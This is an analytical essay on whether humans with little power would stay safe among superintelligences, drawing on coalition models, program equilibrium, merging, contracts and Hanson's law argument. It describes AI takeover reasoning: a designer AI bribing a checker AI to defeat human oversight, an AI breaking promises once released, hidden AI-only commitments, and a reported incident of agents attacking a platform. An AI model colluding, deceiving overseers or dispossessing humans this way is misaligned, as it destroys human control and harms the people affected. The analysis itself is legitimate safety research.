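Protection of this kind can end suddenly. Under majority rule, adding or removing any single member stops a self-enforcing coalition from being self-enforcing. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with Stalin's Politburo, giving five imaginary members powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. All five stay, because the strongest member's 20 is less than the others' combined 22. If the weakest member dies, the strongest outweighs the rest by 20 to 19 and removes them all. If the strongest dies instead, the three weakest expel the member with 10. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, who became the most powerful politician in the country when Stalin died in March 1953 and was overthrown by his colleagues within four months. The numbers were chosen to fit the story, so the example is only weak evidence for the mechanism.

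The model also leaves out whether others can take over a weak party's power, which matters a great deal to that party. Suppose A has a power of 4, B has 3.95 and C has only 0.1. C is safe in the ruling-coalition model because, without C, A would eliminate B. This is about the best case for a party with very little power, and it requires the strong parties to be almost evenly matched. But in a pillage game where wealth is power, A and B could divide C's wealth so that each ends up with half the total. Neither could then pillage the other, so B would no longer need C.

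So the source of C's power matters. If it comes from running a power station, and B could run the station just as well, B can get the same security by seizing the station. C is better off if its power disappears when someone removes C. Human leverage over AI systems today is probably a mix of both kinds. An AI could take over a chip factory once it had robots that could do the work, but it couldn't seize people's willingness to cooperate in the same way.

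### If partners can make binding promises

In both models, a weak player gets protection because the strong players can't trust one another. If player 4 could make a binding promise never to expel player 3, the two of them could expel player 5 and keep 43% and 57% of the resources. Player 3 would no longer be next in line for expulsion, so it would have no reason to defend anyone.

Theories that allow binding deals often predict a minimal winning coalition, one with no more members or power than it needs to win, an idea the political scientist William Riker developed in 1962. Acemoglu and colleagues compare it with their own rule for players with powers 2, 4, 7 and 10. Without binding promises, players 4, 7 and 10 expel player 2. But the winning coalition with the least power is 2 and 10. Player 10 would rather share with the smallest partner that gives it a majority, and player 2 can accept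 if player 10's promise not to expel it is binding.

A weak party can therefore gain from binding promises if the strong need its support. In the earlier example, the newcomer with 2.2 would form the smallest winning coalition with player 5. The newcomer with 0.1 would still be left out, since players 3 and 4 have a majority without it.

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled how a legislature divides a fixed sum. Suppose three members have one vote each and are dividing 100. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, which passes if two of them vote for it, and otherwise they try again. Each expects about 33 on average from another round, so if they are patient, the proposer can win a second vote by offering about 33, and keep about 67. The third member gets nothing. That member had a chance of being the proposer or the chosen partner, but someone without a vote has no such chance,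 because their support would never help a proposal pass.

### The jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) leaves out coalitions. Everyone in the model knows the order of strength, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without losing anything in the process. A division of goods is an equilibrium if no agent both wants and is able to take something from a weaker agent or from the unclaimed goods. One equilibrium results when the strongest agent chooses its favourite bundle of goods, the second strongest chooses from what is left, and so on down to the weakest.

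The weakest agent gets something only if the stronger ones already have all they can use. Piccione and Rubinstein assume a limit on how much each agent can consume because without one, they note, the strongest agent would get all the resources. In one of their examples, there are as many houses as agents and nobody can use more than one, so the weakest agent gets the house that nobody else chose. The same applies to 100 units of land divided among A, B and C, in descending order of strength. If A can use at most 60 units and B at most 30, C keeps 10, but C gets nothing if B can use 40 or more.

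They defend the assumption by pointing to physical limits on what people can consume. That seems reasonable for food and houses. But an agent that wants as much land or computing power as possible has no such limit, or reaches it only after taking everything it can.

Under standard assumptions the jungle equilibrium is efficient, like the outcome of a competitive market, but as in the land example, efficiency doesn't protect the weak. When power comes from wealth, the strong may block even a change that would increase total output. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* gives the example of land redistribution. The new owners might produce more, but the old owners would lose the power to make them pay compensation, so the old owners refuse. By the same reasoning, A might not leave C on its land in return for rent if the land would give C enough power to stop paying.

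A stronger agent may also do better by threatening than by taking. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, model two agents who can trade after any coercion ends, and treat coercion as a threat that the stronger agent makes first. They conclude that coercion rarely gives way to trade at the jungle division. This matters for a weak party only if it has something to trade.

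### Uncertain and costly conflict

Jordan, Acemoglu and colleagues, and Piccione and Rubinstein all assume that everyone knows who is stronger, that the stronger side always wins, and that winning costs little or nothing. These assumptions rarely hold in wars between countries, but they fit better when the gap in power is large and obvious. Rowat and Kerber give the example of merchant ships that surrender to pirates without a fight. Rubinstein points out that a stronger agent can persuade a weaker one to hand over its goods if both know how a fight would end.

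Polborn and Polborn drop the assumption that the stronger side always wins. If attackers with total power $a$ fight defenders with total power $d$, the attackers win with probability

$$\frac{a^k}{a^k + d^k}.$$

The stronger side wins more reliably as the exponent $k$ rises, and at very high values of $k$ the formula comes close to the rule of Acemoglu and colleagues. The losers are eliminated, and the survivors may then fight each other.

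Three players with powers 3, 4 and 5 are safe from one another when the stronger side always wins, but not when $k = 2$. Players 4 and 5 can then attack player 3 together and win 90% of the time. Player 4 knows that player 5 will attack it next, but it has a 39% chance of winning that second fight. Its overall chance of ending up with everything is therefore about 35%, slightly better than the 33% share it has in peace. So player 4 joins the attack on player 3, which it would not do if it were certain to lose to player 5 afterward.

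A more predictable fight creates a different danger. With $k = 5$, player 4 can attack player 5 without the others' consent. Player 3 would have preferred peace, in which it has 25%. But once the fight starts, its chance of being the last survivor is about 16% if it helps player 4, 10% if it stays out and 7% if it helps player 5. So it joins player 4, whose own chance rises to 68%. Polborn and Polborn find that three players remain at peace only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where their powers differ substantially and fights are neither too predictable nor too random.

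History suggests that the risk of being the next victim deters people less than the simpler models predict. Several Politburo members who voted in 1937 to execute Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov were themselves executed within two years. They may have misjudged the danger, gambled as player 4 does, or feared what would happen if they voted no.

Uncertainty about who would win a fight does little to protect a party with negligible power. When $k = 2$, a party with a hundredth of the attackers' power wins about one fight in 10,000.

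The weaker party could get more protection if the stronger parties lost something by expelling it. In the ruling-coalition example, expelling the newcomer with 0.1 gives the other three less than 1% of the resources between them. If each of them lost 0.5% in the expulsion, they would leave the newcomer alone. Such a small loss is enough because the newcomer's share is small. In the original land example, the third party lives on 30 of the 100 units, and A and B would each gain 15 units by taking them. To be deterred, they would each have to lose more than that in the eviction, and since the third party can't resist, most of the loss would have to come from somewhere else.

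## What can superintelligences do in a negotiation that humans cannot?

The weak players in the last section were often safe only because the strong couldn't rely on one another's promises. Superintelligences might be able to make promises that other superintelligences can rely on. If humans can't take part, the weak lose the protection that came from distrust and get nothing in return.

Game theorists have mostly had people and states in mind, and their models usually assume that:

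- the players' minds are private, so each has to guess what the others intend;
- the players and their preferences stay the same throughout;
- a contract binds only if someone outside the game enforces it;
- everyone thinks at roughly the same speed.

All four assumptions could fail between superintelligences.

### Programs that read each other

The cost of private minds is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with A's first:

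| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting, and the same goes for B. So both defect and get 0, although they could have had 2 each. Promising to cooperate doesn't help if they play only once, because neither can see whether the other means it.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the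 player who switched gets at most 0.

One extra comment in the code would break this arrangement. In 2014 Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, proposed a more robust program, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues study a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches every proof up to a fixed length.

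It isn't obvious what DupocBot does against a copy of itself, because each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's. In fact they cooperate, thanks to a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

1. Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.
2. The code shows that if there is a short enough proof of P, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
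4. So there is a proof of P. If the search limit is high enough, both copies find it and cooperate.

DupocBot does as follows against four opponents:

| Opponent | DupocBot gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of DupocBot | 2 | 2 |
| A program that always defects | 0 | 0 |
| A program that always cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| A program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect | 3 | −1 |

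The last result was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues settled it for their proof system. Neither program finds the proof it searches for, so each falls back on its default. The program that cooperates by default loses to DupocBot, which never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Programs like these could supply the binding promises that the ruling-coalition model lacked. For example, A and B could commit to splitting the land 55–45 and leaving each other alone afterward.

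But players that can read each other's programs can sustain many different deals. Tennenholtz showed that they can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. That includes deals in which A and B leave the third party's land alone, and mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Reading each other's code makes A and B better at keeping whichever agreement they prefer, and self-interested agents that want land will prefer an agreement that gives them the third party's land too.

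### When only one side can read the other

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if a player can change its conduct without the other side being able to tell, then in any equilibrium where nobody randomises, that player does whatever is best for itself, given what the other side does.

Suppose an AI can read a human's intentions perfectly, but the human can't tell a cooperative AI from a treacherous one. The AI will then defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The human would get −1 by cooperating and can always get at least 0 by defecting, so the human defects too and gains nothing from being easy to read.

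Most real cases would fall between full transparency and none. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs partial information about their opponents. They varied the amount of information and how likely an opponent had to be of a suitable type before a program would cooperate. With a required probability of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a required probability of 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough.

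These thresholds depend on the eight programs and aren't estimates for real AI systems. But they suggest that agents might be able to cooperate without understanding each other completely, and that cooperation could appear quite suddenly as their understanding improves.

### Merging into one agent

Two superintelligences might also merge by building a successor to act for both of them and giving it their resources.

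A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 suggests what the successor would want. Suppose it chooses consistently, as a maximiser of expected utility, and always prefers an option that both its makers prefer. Then, if the makers agree about the probabilities, it acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities:

$$W = w_A\,u_A + w_B\,u_B$$

A and B can negotiate the weights. If each agent's utility is the square root of the land it holds, weights of 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B give A 55% of the land and B 45%. If utility is proportional to land, unequal weights would give all the land to the agent with the larger weight. To share it, A and B would need equal weights, and because those leave the successor indifferent between splits, they would also have to write the split into its instructions.

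Agents with different beliefs can do better than fixed weights. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Andrew Critch showed that an efficient successor shifts weight over time toward the party whose beliefs predicted events more accurately. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks there is an 80% chance of ore under the land while B thinks the chance is 40%. The weights become 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B if the successor finds ore, or 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B if it finds none. Both agree to this in advance because each expects to gain from the bet.

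The third party's utility isn't in the sum, so its weight is zero. Even if the third party predicted better than A or B, its weight would stay at zero, because Critch's rule multiplies a party's existing weight by a measure of its predictive accuracy. The third party's welfare can affect the successor only if A or B already cared about it.

A merger also removes the rivalry that a weak party might have exploited. In the earlier example, the tribe could at least offer to help one industrial nation against the other. If the two nations merged, there would be no rival for the tribe to help.

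Item 35 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* describes how this could defeat a plan to use one AI to check another. Suppose humans ask one AI to design nanotechnology and a second to check the designs. The designer secretly wants staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. The checker must be able to verify this commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks rules out human-level intelligences.

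That version relies on logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. So the designer treats its later decision to reward the checker as determining what the checker predicts now. Yudkowsky also gives a simpler version, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its nanotechnology. A superhuman checker could see that this successor would divide the universe between the two AIs, while the human overseers would see only a design that had passed inspection.

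### Contracts without courts

People often rely on courts to make promises binding, and recent experiments show that AI agents can benefit from enforcement as well. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They told each model to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates, the average payoffs were:

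| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One game, no help | 0.07 |
| Repeated games with the same partners | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can choose for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts that pay players for particular actions | 0.80 |

The models proposed the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, payoffs under contracts and mediators rose to almost 1.

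*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies how contracts affect unequal partners. In its game, two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so each may need the other to give up chips for some of its steps. They can promise to do this, but nothing enforces the promise. Across six models and 80 boards, players broke 32% of these promises on average.

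When a contract written as code made the payments automatic, the average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the 40 boards where only one player could finish alone, the contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and didn't significantly change the stronger player's.

This is encouraging for weak parties, but the weaker player still had chips that the stronger player could use for some of its steps. The weaker player also did well partly because the stronger player bargained badly. With another kind of contract, in which players share points at the end, stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Neither experiment includes a player who has nothing to offer and is harmed by the others' deal.

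In both experiments, the researchers' software enforced the contracts. Superintelligences with no court above them would have to enforce their own contracts, perhaps by reading each other's programs or building a joint successor. The results show that AI agents can use an enforcement mechanism they are given, but not that they can build one.

### Thinking faster

A difference in speed can change the terms of a deal even when both sides have something to offer. Suppose an AI and a human play Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, and both lose value at the same rate for each hour of delay. If the AI takes $\tau_{AI}$ hours to prepare a counter-offer and the human takes $\tau_H$, then for short delays the AI's share of the gains is approximately

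$$\frac{\tau_H}{\tau_{AI} + \tau_H}.$$

If the human takes 99 times as long as the AI to make a counteroffer, the AI gets 99% of the gains, because refusing an offer means a long wait for the human and a short one for the AI. The advantage would disappear if the AI were also 99 times as impatient per hour, which might be true of a mind that discounted by its own subjective time. An agent that only wants as much land as possible in the end has no obvious reason to discount that way.

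Two fast agents could also finish negotiating before a slow party knew that talks had started. A weak party that would have been a useful ally may then be too late to offer help.

### Why rational parties fight

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states go to war when war destroys things they could have divided. His two main explanations were private information and the inability to commit. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies both to conflicts between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power.

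Suppose A and B dispute a pot worth 1. A would win a war with probability $p$, and the war would destroy a fraction $d$ of the pot. A's expected payoff from war is $p(1-d)$, and B's is $(1-p)(1-d)$. With $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$, each expected payoff is 0.4, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

Private information can eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division of the pot can give both of them that much. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

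The commitment problem can cause war even if both sides know everything. Suppose A and B are dividing a pot worth 1 a year for ten years, and a war now would settle who gets all of it. B expects 0.4 a year from fighting, or 4 in total. But if A's chance of winning will rise to 90% after the first year, B can count on only 0.08 a year from then on. Even if A gave B all of the first year's pot, B would get just 1.72 from ten years of peace, so B attacks now. A would be willing to promise B more in later years, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

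Goldstein expects both problems to be unusually severe between humans and AIs. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and benchmark scores are weak evidence of who would win a war. The two sides have never fought, might use unfamiliar weapons, and may reason differently from the same evidence. Goldstein also expects humans to be overconfident, because many will keep thinking of AIs as tools.

Humans would be in B's position in the example above, since AI capabilities are likely to keep growing, possibly in sudden jumps. Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. For instance, an AI that accepted an off switch would lose much of its ability to hold humans to their side of the deal, and humans would lose their ability to enforce the AI's side if they allowed it to improve itself.

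A third difficulty is how to limit a war once it starts. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore gains from holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human armies have often coordinated on obvious boundaries such as coastlines, or on sparing civilians. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, so they may have no similar rule to coordinate on.

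Both of Fearon's problems could be much smaller between superintelligences. They might estimate each other's strength by inspecting each other's systems, and commit to agreements by using programs the other can read or by merging. They would then waste less on fighting each other, but their dealings with humans would remain as difficult as Goldstein describes.

Solving both problems would still do little for humans who were already powerless. If an AI had a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 0.1% of the resources at stake, humans could expect between about 0.1% and 0.2% of those resources, even with perfect information and binding promises. Goldstein therefore leaves much stronger AIs out of the analysis and compares them to people who step on anthills. The commitment problem harms humans earlier, while they still have leverage that they could try to trade for a secure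 share of the future.

### Promises that humans can't check

Nate Soares has argued that such an exchange would fail, because a human who can't verify an AI's promise gives the AI no reason to keep it. Suppose humans have confined an AI that wants only paperclips, and it offers them half the universe in return for its release. Since it will be free before it has to hand anything over, being the sort of AI that keeps its promise benefits it only if humans would have refused to release one that would break it. Humans who decide that a 50% chance of half the universe is good enough will release either kind.

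One can work out how good the humans' judgement has to be. Suppose they would release an AI that really will pay with probability $h$, and the best-disguised traitor with probability $t$. If the AI has promised them a share $s$, it does better by being honest only if

$$(1-s)\,h > t.$$

When the promised share is half, the humans have to be more than twice as likely to release the honest AI as the traitor. When it is 1%, they need to be only about 1% more likely to do so. Humans who ask for less can therefore use a weaker test. But $t$ is the chance that they release a traitor using the best disguise it can devise. If that disguise is perfect, $h$ and $t$ are equal, and the AI will break a promise of any size.

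An honest AI would want humans to understand it, but a dishonest one would want to seem just as understandable. Soares adds that an AI could include a part that another superintelligence can interpret but humans can't, and keep its promises only to those who can read it. It could then betray humans without losing its reputation among other superintelligences.

Soares also doubts that humans who could verify such a promise would need it, since they could probably use the same understanding to build an AI that treated them well without any bargain. This seems less certain, because checking one commitment might be much easier than building a mind with the right goals, just as checking a proof is often easier than finding one.

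Humans could ask a second AI to do the checking, but they would then have to trust that AI, which is the arrangement that fails in item 35.

### Can superintelligences really trust each other?

The argument so far depends on superintelligences being able to read one another. DupocBot is a few lines of code, but today's AI systems are neural networks, whose billions of numerical parameters are hard for anyone to interpret, including other AIs. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains to bridge this gap.

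Language models can already read the code of a simple strategy and predict fairly well how it will play. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names didn't reveal the strategy, and 84% of the time after the researchers had scrambled every name in the code.

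In a second experiment, agents wrote programs to play against each other, and each could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Agents told to deceive wrote misleading code but did not score much better than their opponents. Newer models would probably read code better than these older ones did, but predicting a short script is very different from predicting a mind as capable as one's own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also assume that each agent sees the code that will actually run.

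In practice, that assumption may be the hardest to meet. An AI could show its rival one program while running another, or keep a second system hidden elsewhere. Because neural networks are hard to inspect, superintelligences could instead design a successor that is easy to check, and both could watch it being built. They would still have to inspect each other's hardware and hand over their resources in stages, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any one step. None of this looks impossible for agents far more capable than humans, but nobody has demonstrated it.

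Another objection is that AIs will have different owners, who would want to examine their own systems closely while keeping them secret from competitors. Owners could also use many of the tools that would help AIs verify each other, so AIs might become able to trust one another at about the same time as humans became able to oversee them. This objection is serious while owners remain in control, but much weaker once AIs can decide for themselves what to reveal.

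AIs may also cooperate without formal verification. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked the Hugging Face platform in 2026 ended their own runs to get information for others. But those agents shared a goal, so the incident is weak evidence about agents with different goals.

If the sceptics are right, some weak parties regain the protection that distrust gave them in the earlier models. A powerless party gains much less, because in the pillage game A and B could divide C's land without promising each other anything, as long as they ended up equally strong.

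Commitments can also cause conflict, as in the earlier case of two AIs that lock in incompatible demands. Suppose A and B are dividing the 70 units of land they would save by agreeing. Each can either stay flexible or lock in a demand for 50. If both stay flexible, they get 35 each. If only one locks in, it gets 50 and the other gets 20. If both lock in, the talks fail and neither gains anything. When they choose at the same time and play the symmetric equilibrium, each locks in with probability 3/7, so the talks fail about 18% of the time.

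If one agent can see that the other has made a binding commitment, its best response is to accept 20. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it has learned much about the other or thought through the consequences. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. The problem may be worse between agents that can predict each other, because one could try to commit before the other exists, expecting the other to give way later.

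Programs that respond to each other's code could prevent some of these clashes, for example by demanding half and fighting only if the other side demands more. They could still clash if they disagreed about what counted as half, which could easily happen between agents that value different things. An agent that had bound itself to fight would then have to do so, even if both sides could see that it was a mistake, and anyone living in the contested zone would be caught in the war.

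## Would a law that AIs keep among themselves protect humans?

Superintelligences that couldn't fully trust one another would still want to avoid fighting over everything they own. People use law to avoid such fights. They keep track of who owns what, and most of them side against thieves. The economist Robin Hanson expects AIs to need law too, and thinks humans could live safely under it even with no useful skills left to sell.

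### Living as retirees

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that such a law would protect humans. He compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in another country. A retiree has few skills to offer, so the locals' values matter little as long as they are law-abiding enough to leave a newcomer's savings alone. Humans would likewise live on property they already owned, provided the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as with each other.

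But the robots could agree to change the law and take the property. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, posted the next day, Hanson replied that any society could already do this to some small group, such as retirees or everyone over 100, but that the effort and the risk deter it. Organising a majority takes a lot of effort, so the victims have to own enough to make it worthwhile. And once a majority has robbed one group, the next robbery is easier to organise, so everyone has more reason to fear being the next victim.

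Groups that are well integrated into society are especially risky to single out. They hear about plans against them early, and they can retaliate against whoever proposed the plan, suggest a different victim or resist. Their removal also disrupts the lives of everyone who deals with them. In a 1994 essay on uploads, which are computer emulations of human minds, Hanson imagined short people killing all the tall people one night. Short people have reasons not to do this, because they know that blond people might be killed next week and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so Hanson wanted uploads to live, work and borrow alongside everyone else.

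In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson later suggested starting with contracts for retirement and inheritance. If courts enforced them consistently for long enough, later generations would hesitate to break them, for fear of weakening the other contracts they relied on.

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, who works at an AI company, makes a recent version of the argument. Alaska's wealth is roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. Assadi argues that they hold back mainly because a seizure on that scale would destroy trust in property everywhere. Even an AI that wants only paperclips could work, invest and buy them. It would rather own everything, but it might judge a revolution too risky.

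Assadi's main historical evidence is the Bolshevik policy of War Communism, under which Russian industrial output fell by about 80%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people who ran the farms and factories. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) objects that property rights are useful because they let people who do useful work plan and invest. If humans do no useful work, robbing them can harm the economy only indirectly, through what the AIs conclude about their own safety.

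One can work out how worried an AI would have to be. Suppose humans own a fraction $h$ of all wealth, and the AIs would divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI with wealth $w$ would then have $w/(1-h)$. If the precedent created a probability $q$ that it would later lose everything, its expected wealth would be $(1-q)\,w/(1-h)$. It does better by leaving humans alone if

$$q > h.$$

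If humans own 30% of everything, like the third party in the original land example, the AI would leave them alone only if it thought robbing them carried more than a 30% risk of ruin. If they own 0.1%, a risk slightly above 0.1% is enough. Humans are therefore safer with a small share of a very rich world, as long as $q$ isn't zero. If the AIs see no connection between robbing humans and robbing one another, this argument gives them no reason to spare humans.

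### Taking eggs from a hen

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs would probably not take an AI's theft from humans as a sign that it would steal from other AIs. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you wouldn't conclude that the farmer might rob you. Humans never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored the property of people from other cultures. Two AIs could likewise respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's.

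Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may not need to judge one another by reputation. If an AI can inspect another's mind and see whether it plans to steal, it learns little more from how the other treats humans. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the power to make all the big decisions. They expect humans would end up running the city, though they don't claim to know when or how.

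Unlike hens, humans would start as owners in the same system as the AIs. If AIs start buying shares while humans still run the economy, the same share registers will list both. Removing the humans would mean that an entry no longer guaranteed ownership, which might worry an AI whose own wealth consisted of such entries. But honoring every entry except those of humans is a simple rule, and AIs that could make binding commitments could adopt it.

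The mouse city illustrates a different problem, which is that owners who can't understand or defend their rights tend to lose them. Children with trust funds can't do either, but they keep their property because other people enforce the trusts. Whether a binding law protected humans would likewise depend on who enforced it, and in a world run by AIs, the enforcers would be AIs.

AIs might not need law. Wei Dai, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, quotes Hanson's retirement passage and replies that AIs that can merge their utility functions would have no reason to use law to keep the peace. The abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), argues that people value law partly because they are biased, can process only so much information and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limits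 have less reason to value it.

Assadi replies that AIs would probably still have some private information and some trouble making commitments, and that one side could hide a back door in an AI built jointly to enforce a treaty. So AIs might well need law for some time. But the hen argument doesn't depend on perfect mind-reading or merging, because AIs that badly needed law could still write laws that covered only themselves.

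### What holds a law together

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who at first found Hanson's argument unlikely, asked which causes of legal stability apply to any agents and which depend on human nature. Most people would feel bad about robbing a helpless minority, and many go along with the majority. AIs might not share either trait to the same degree. The safety of retirees today is therefore weak evidence for Hanson's argument, because compassion could explain it just as well as law.

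Two other causes seem more general. One is Hanson's point about precedent, and the other is that a plot to break the law is hard to organise, because the plotters need a majority and anyone they approach might report them.

This second obstacle depends heavily on how many AIs there are. Suppose there are twenty equally powerful AIs, and one of them wants to rob the humans. It needs ten partners for a majority. If each AI it approaches has a 1% chance of reporting the plot, it can recruit all ten without being caught about 90% of the time. With 1,000 AIs, it would need 500 partners and would succeed less than 1% of the time. A law among a few powerful AIs is therefore much easier to overturn than a law among many weaker ones.

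A clear dividing line can remove both obstacles. If every AI already expects the others to side against humans, none has to recruit the others or has a reason to report a plan that the majority supports. The line also gives the AIs an obvious place to stop, so each would feel less threatened by the robbing of humans. This lowers $q$ in the formula above.

The difference between humans and AIs looks like such a line. Assadi doubts that it would matter much, because most natural divisions don't lead to war, and the AIs could just as well split into rival coalitions with humans in several of them. This seems plausible while humans are useful allies, but once they aren't, a coalition gives up little by leaving them out. Grace thought that a wide range of AIs and human-machine mixtures would blur the line, and that separate legal systems for humans and AIs would sharpen it.

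### Empires that divided other people's land

In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Daniel Kokotajlo compared Hanson's position to that of a Native American who expects to benefit from whatever laws the European nations keep among themselves. The Europeans fought each other constantly, yet they divided other continents among themselves more or less peacefully. In 1494, for example, Spain and Portugal agreed to split newly reached lands along a line through the Atlantic. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen states set rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part.

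Rivalry between empires protected some weaker states. In 1896 Britain and France, which had colonies on either side of Siam (now Thailand), agreed to keep their armies out of its central river valley. Each preferred an independent Siam to a border with the other. Siam survived, although it had to cede territory to both. But an uninhabited strip of land could also have separated the two empires, so a buffer zone between superintelligences might have no people in it.

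The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, did well for much of the 18th century because Britain and France each wanted them as allies, or at least neutral. After Britain defeated France in Canada, the British commander Jeffrey Amherst cut back the gifts that Native nations had come to expect. The Haudenosaunee had been protected because they could help either side, which a powerless party can't do.

Assadi argues that people tend to exaggerate how much conquerors took. The British didn't confiscate all the property in India, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But the British wanted Indian taxes and soldiers, so this is weak evidence about how conquerors treat people who have nothing to offer. Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which conquerors clearly benefited from taking everything. The Europeans there were vastly better armed and found no authorities to negotiate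 with. The difference in power between superintelligences and humans might be even greater, although they could at least talk to each other.

The removal of the Cherokees is a closer test of Hanson's argument, because they had adopted much of the settlers' way of life. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but in 1838 the federal government drove most of the Cherokees out anyway. Assadi points out that this hurt Americans, because other tribes became less willing to trust their offers and the wars with them got worse. But this harm came from dealings with other Native peoples. White landowners don't seem to have concluded that their own land titles were unsafe, and the law they kept among themselves survived.

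### Which AIs would fear being next?

White Americans had an obvious reason to feel safe because they were on the protected side of the line. AIs whose abilities differ widely might feel less safe. Assadi imagines weak A AIs, middling B AIs and very capable C AIs. If the other AIs dispossess humans for being useless, the A AIs can see that they will one day be useless too, while still owning what they have saved.

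Filan suggests that the AIs might take property only from the useless, sparing the A AIs because they still do some of the work. Assadi replies that this only postpones the problem, because such a rule is bad for anyone who expects to become obsolete. Assadi also considers whether AIs could avoid obsolescence through constant upgrades, and asks why humans couldn't do the same. Filan answers that designers can make AIs easy to upgrade, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be.

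An AI that only wants more land might not mind becoming obsolete. It could hand its land to a more capable successor with the same goal and shut itself down. It would still object to an agent with a different goal taking the land, but it would not need a law that protected the obsolete.

Whether sparing humans helps the A AIs also depends on what restrains the C AIs. If the C AIs could take the A AIs' property whenever they liked, sparing humans would help the A AIs only if it preserved a habit of respecting property that the C AIs would otherwise abandon. If power alone restrains the C AIs, the A AIs should defend humans only where losing them would tip the balance of power, as in the ruling-coalition model, and losing humans with negligible power wouldn't tip it.

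The most capable AIs may not fear being next. In Filan's example, they do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do the other 40%, and humans do none. Assadi thinks the strongest AIs might still leave humans' property alone, because frightened weaker AIs could go on strike or demand higher wages. Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year and the weaker AIs earn 40 of them. If they demanded 5% more after seeing humans lose everything, the strongest AIs would pay an extra 2 units a year. That would outweigh the gain from taking the humans' property if it yielded 1 unit a year, but not if it yielded 10.

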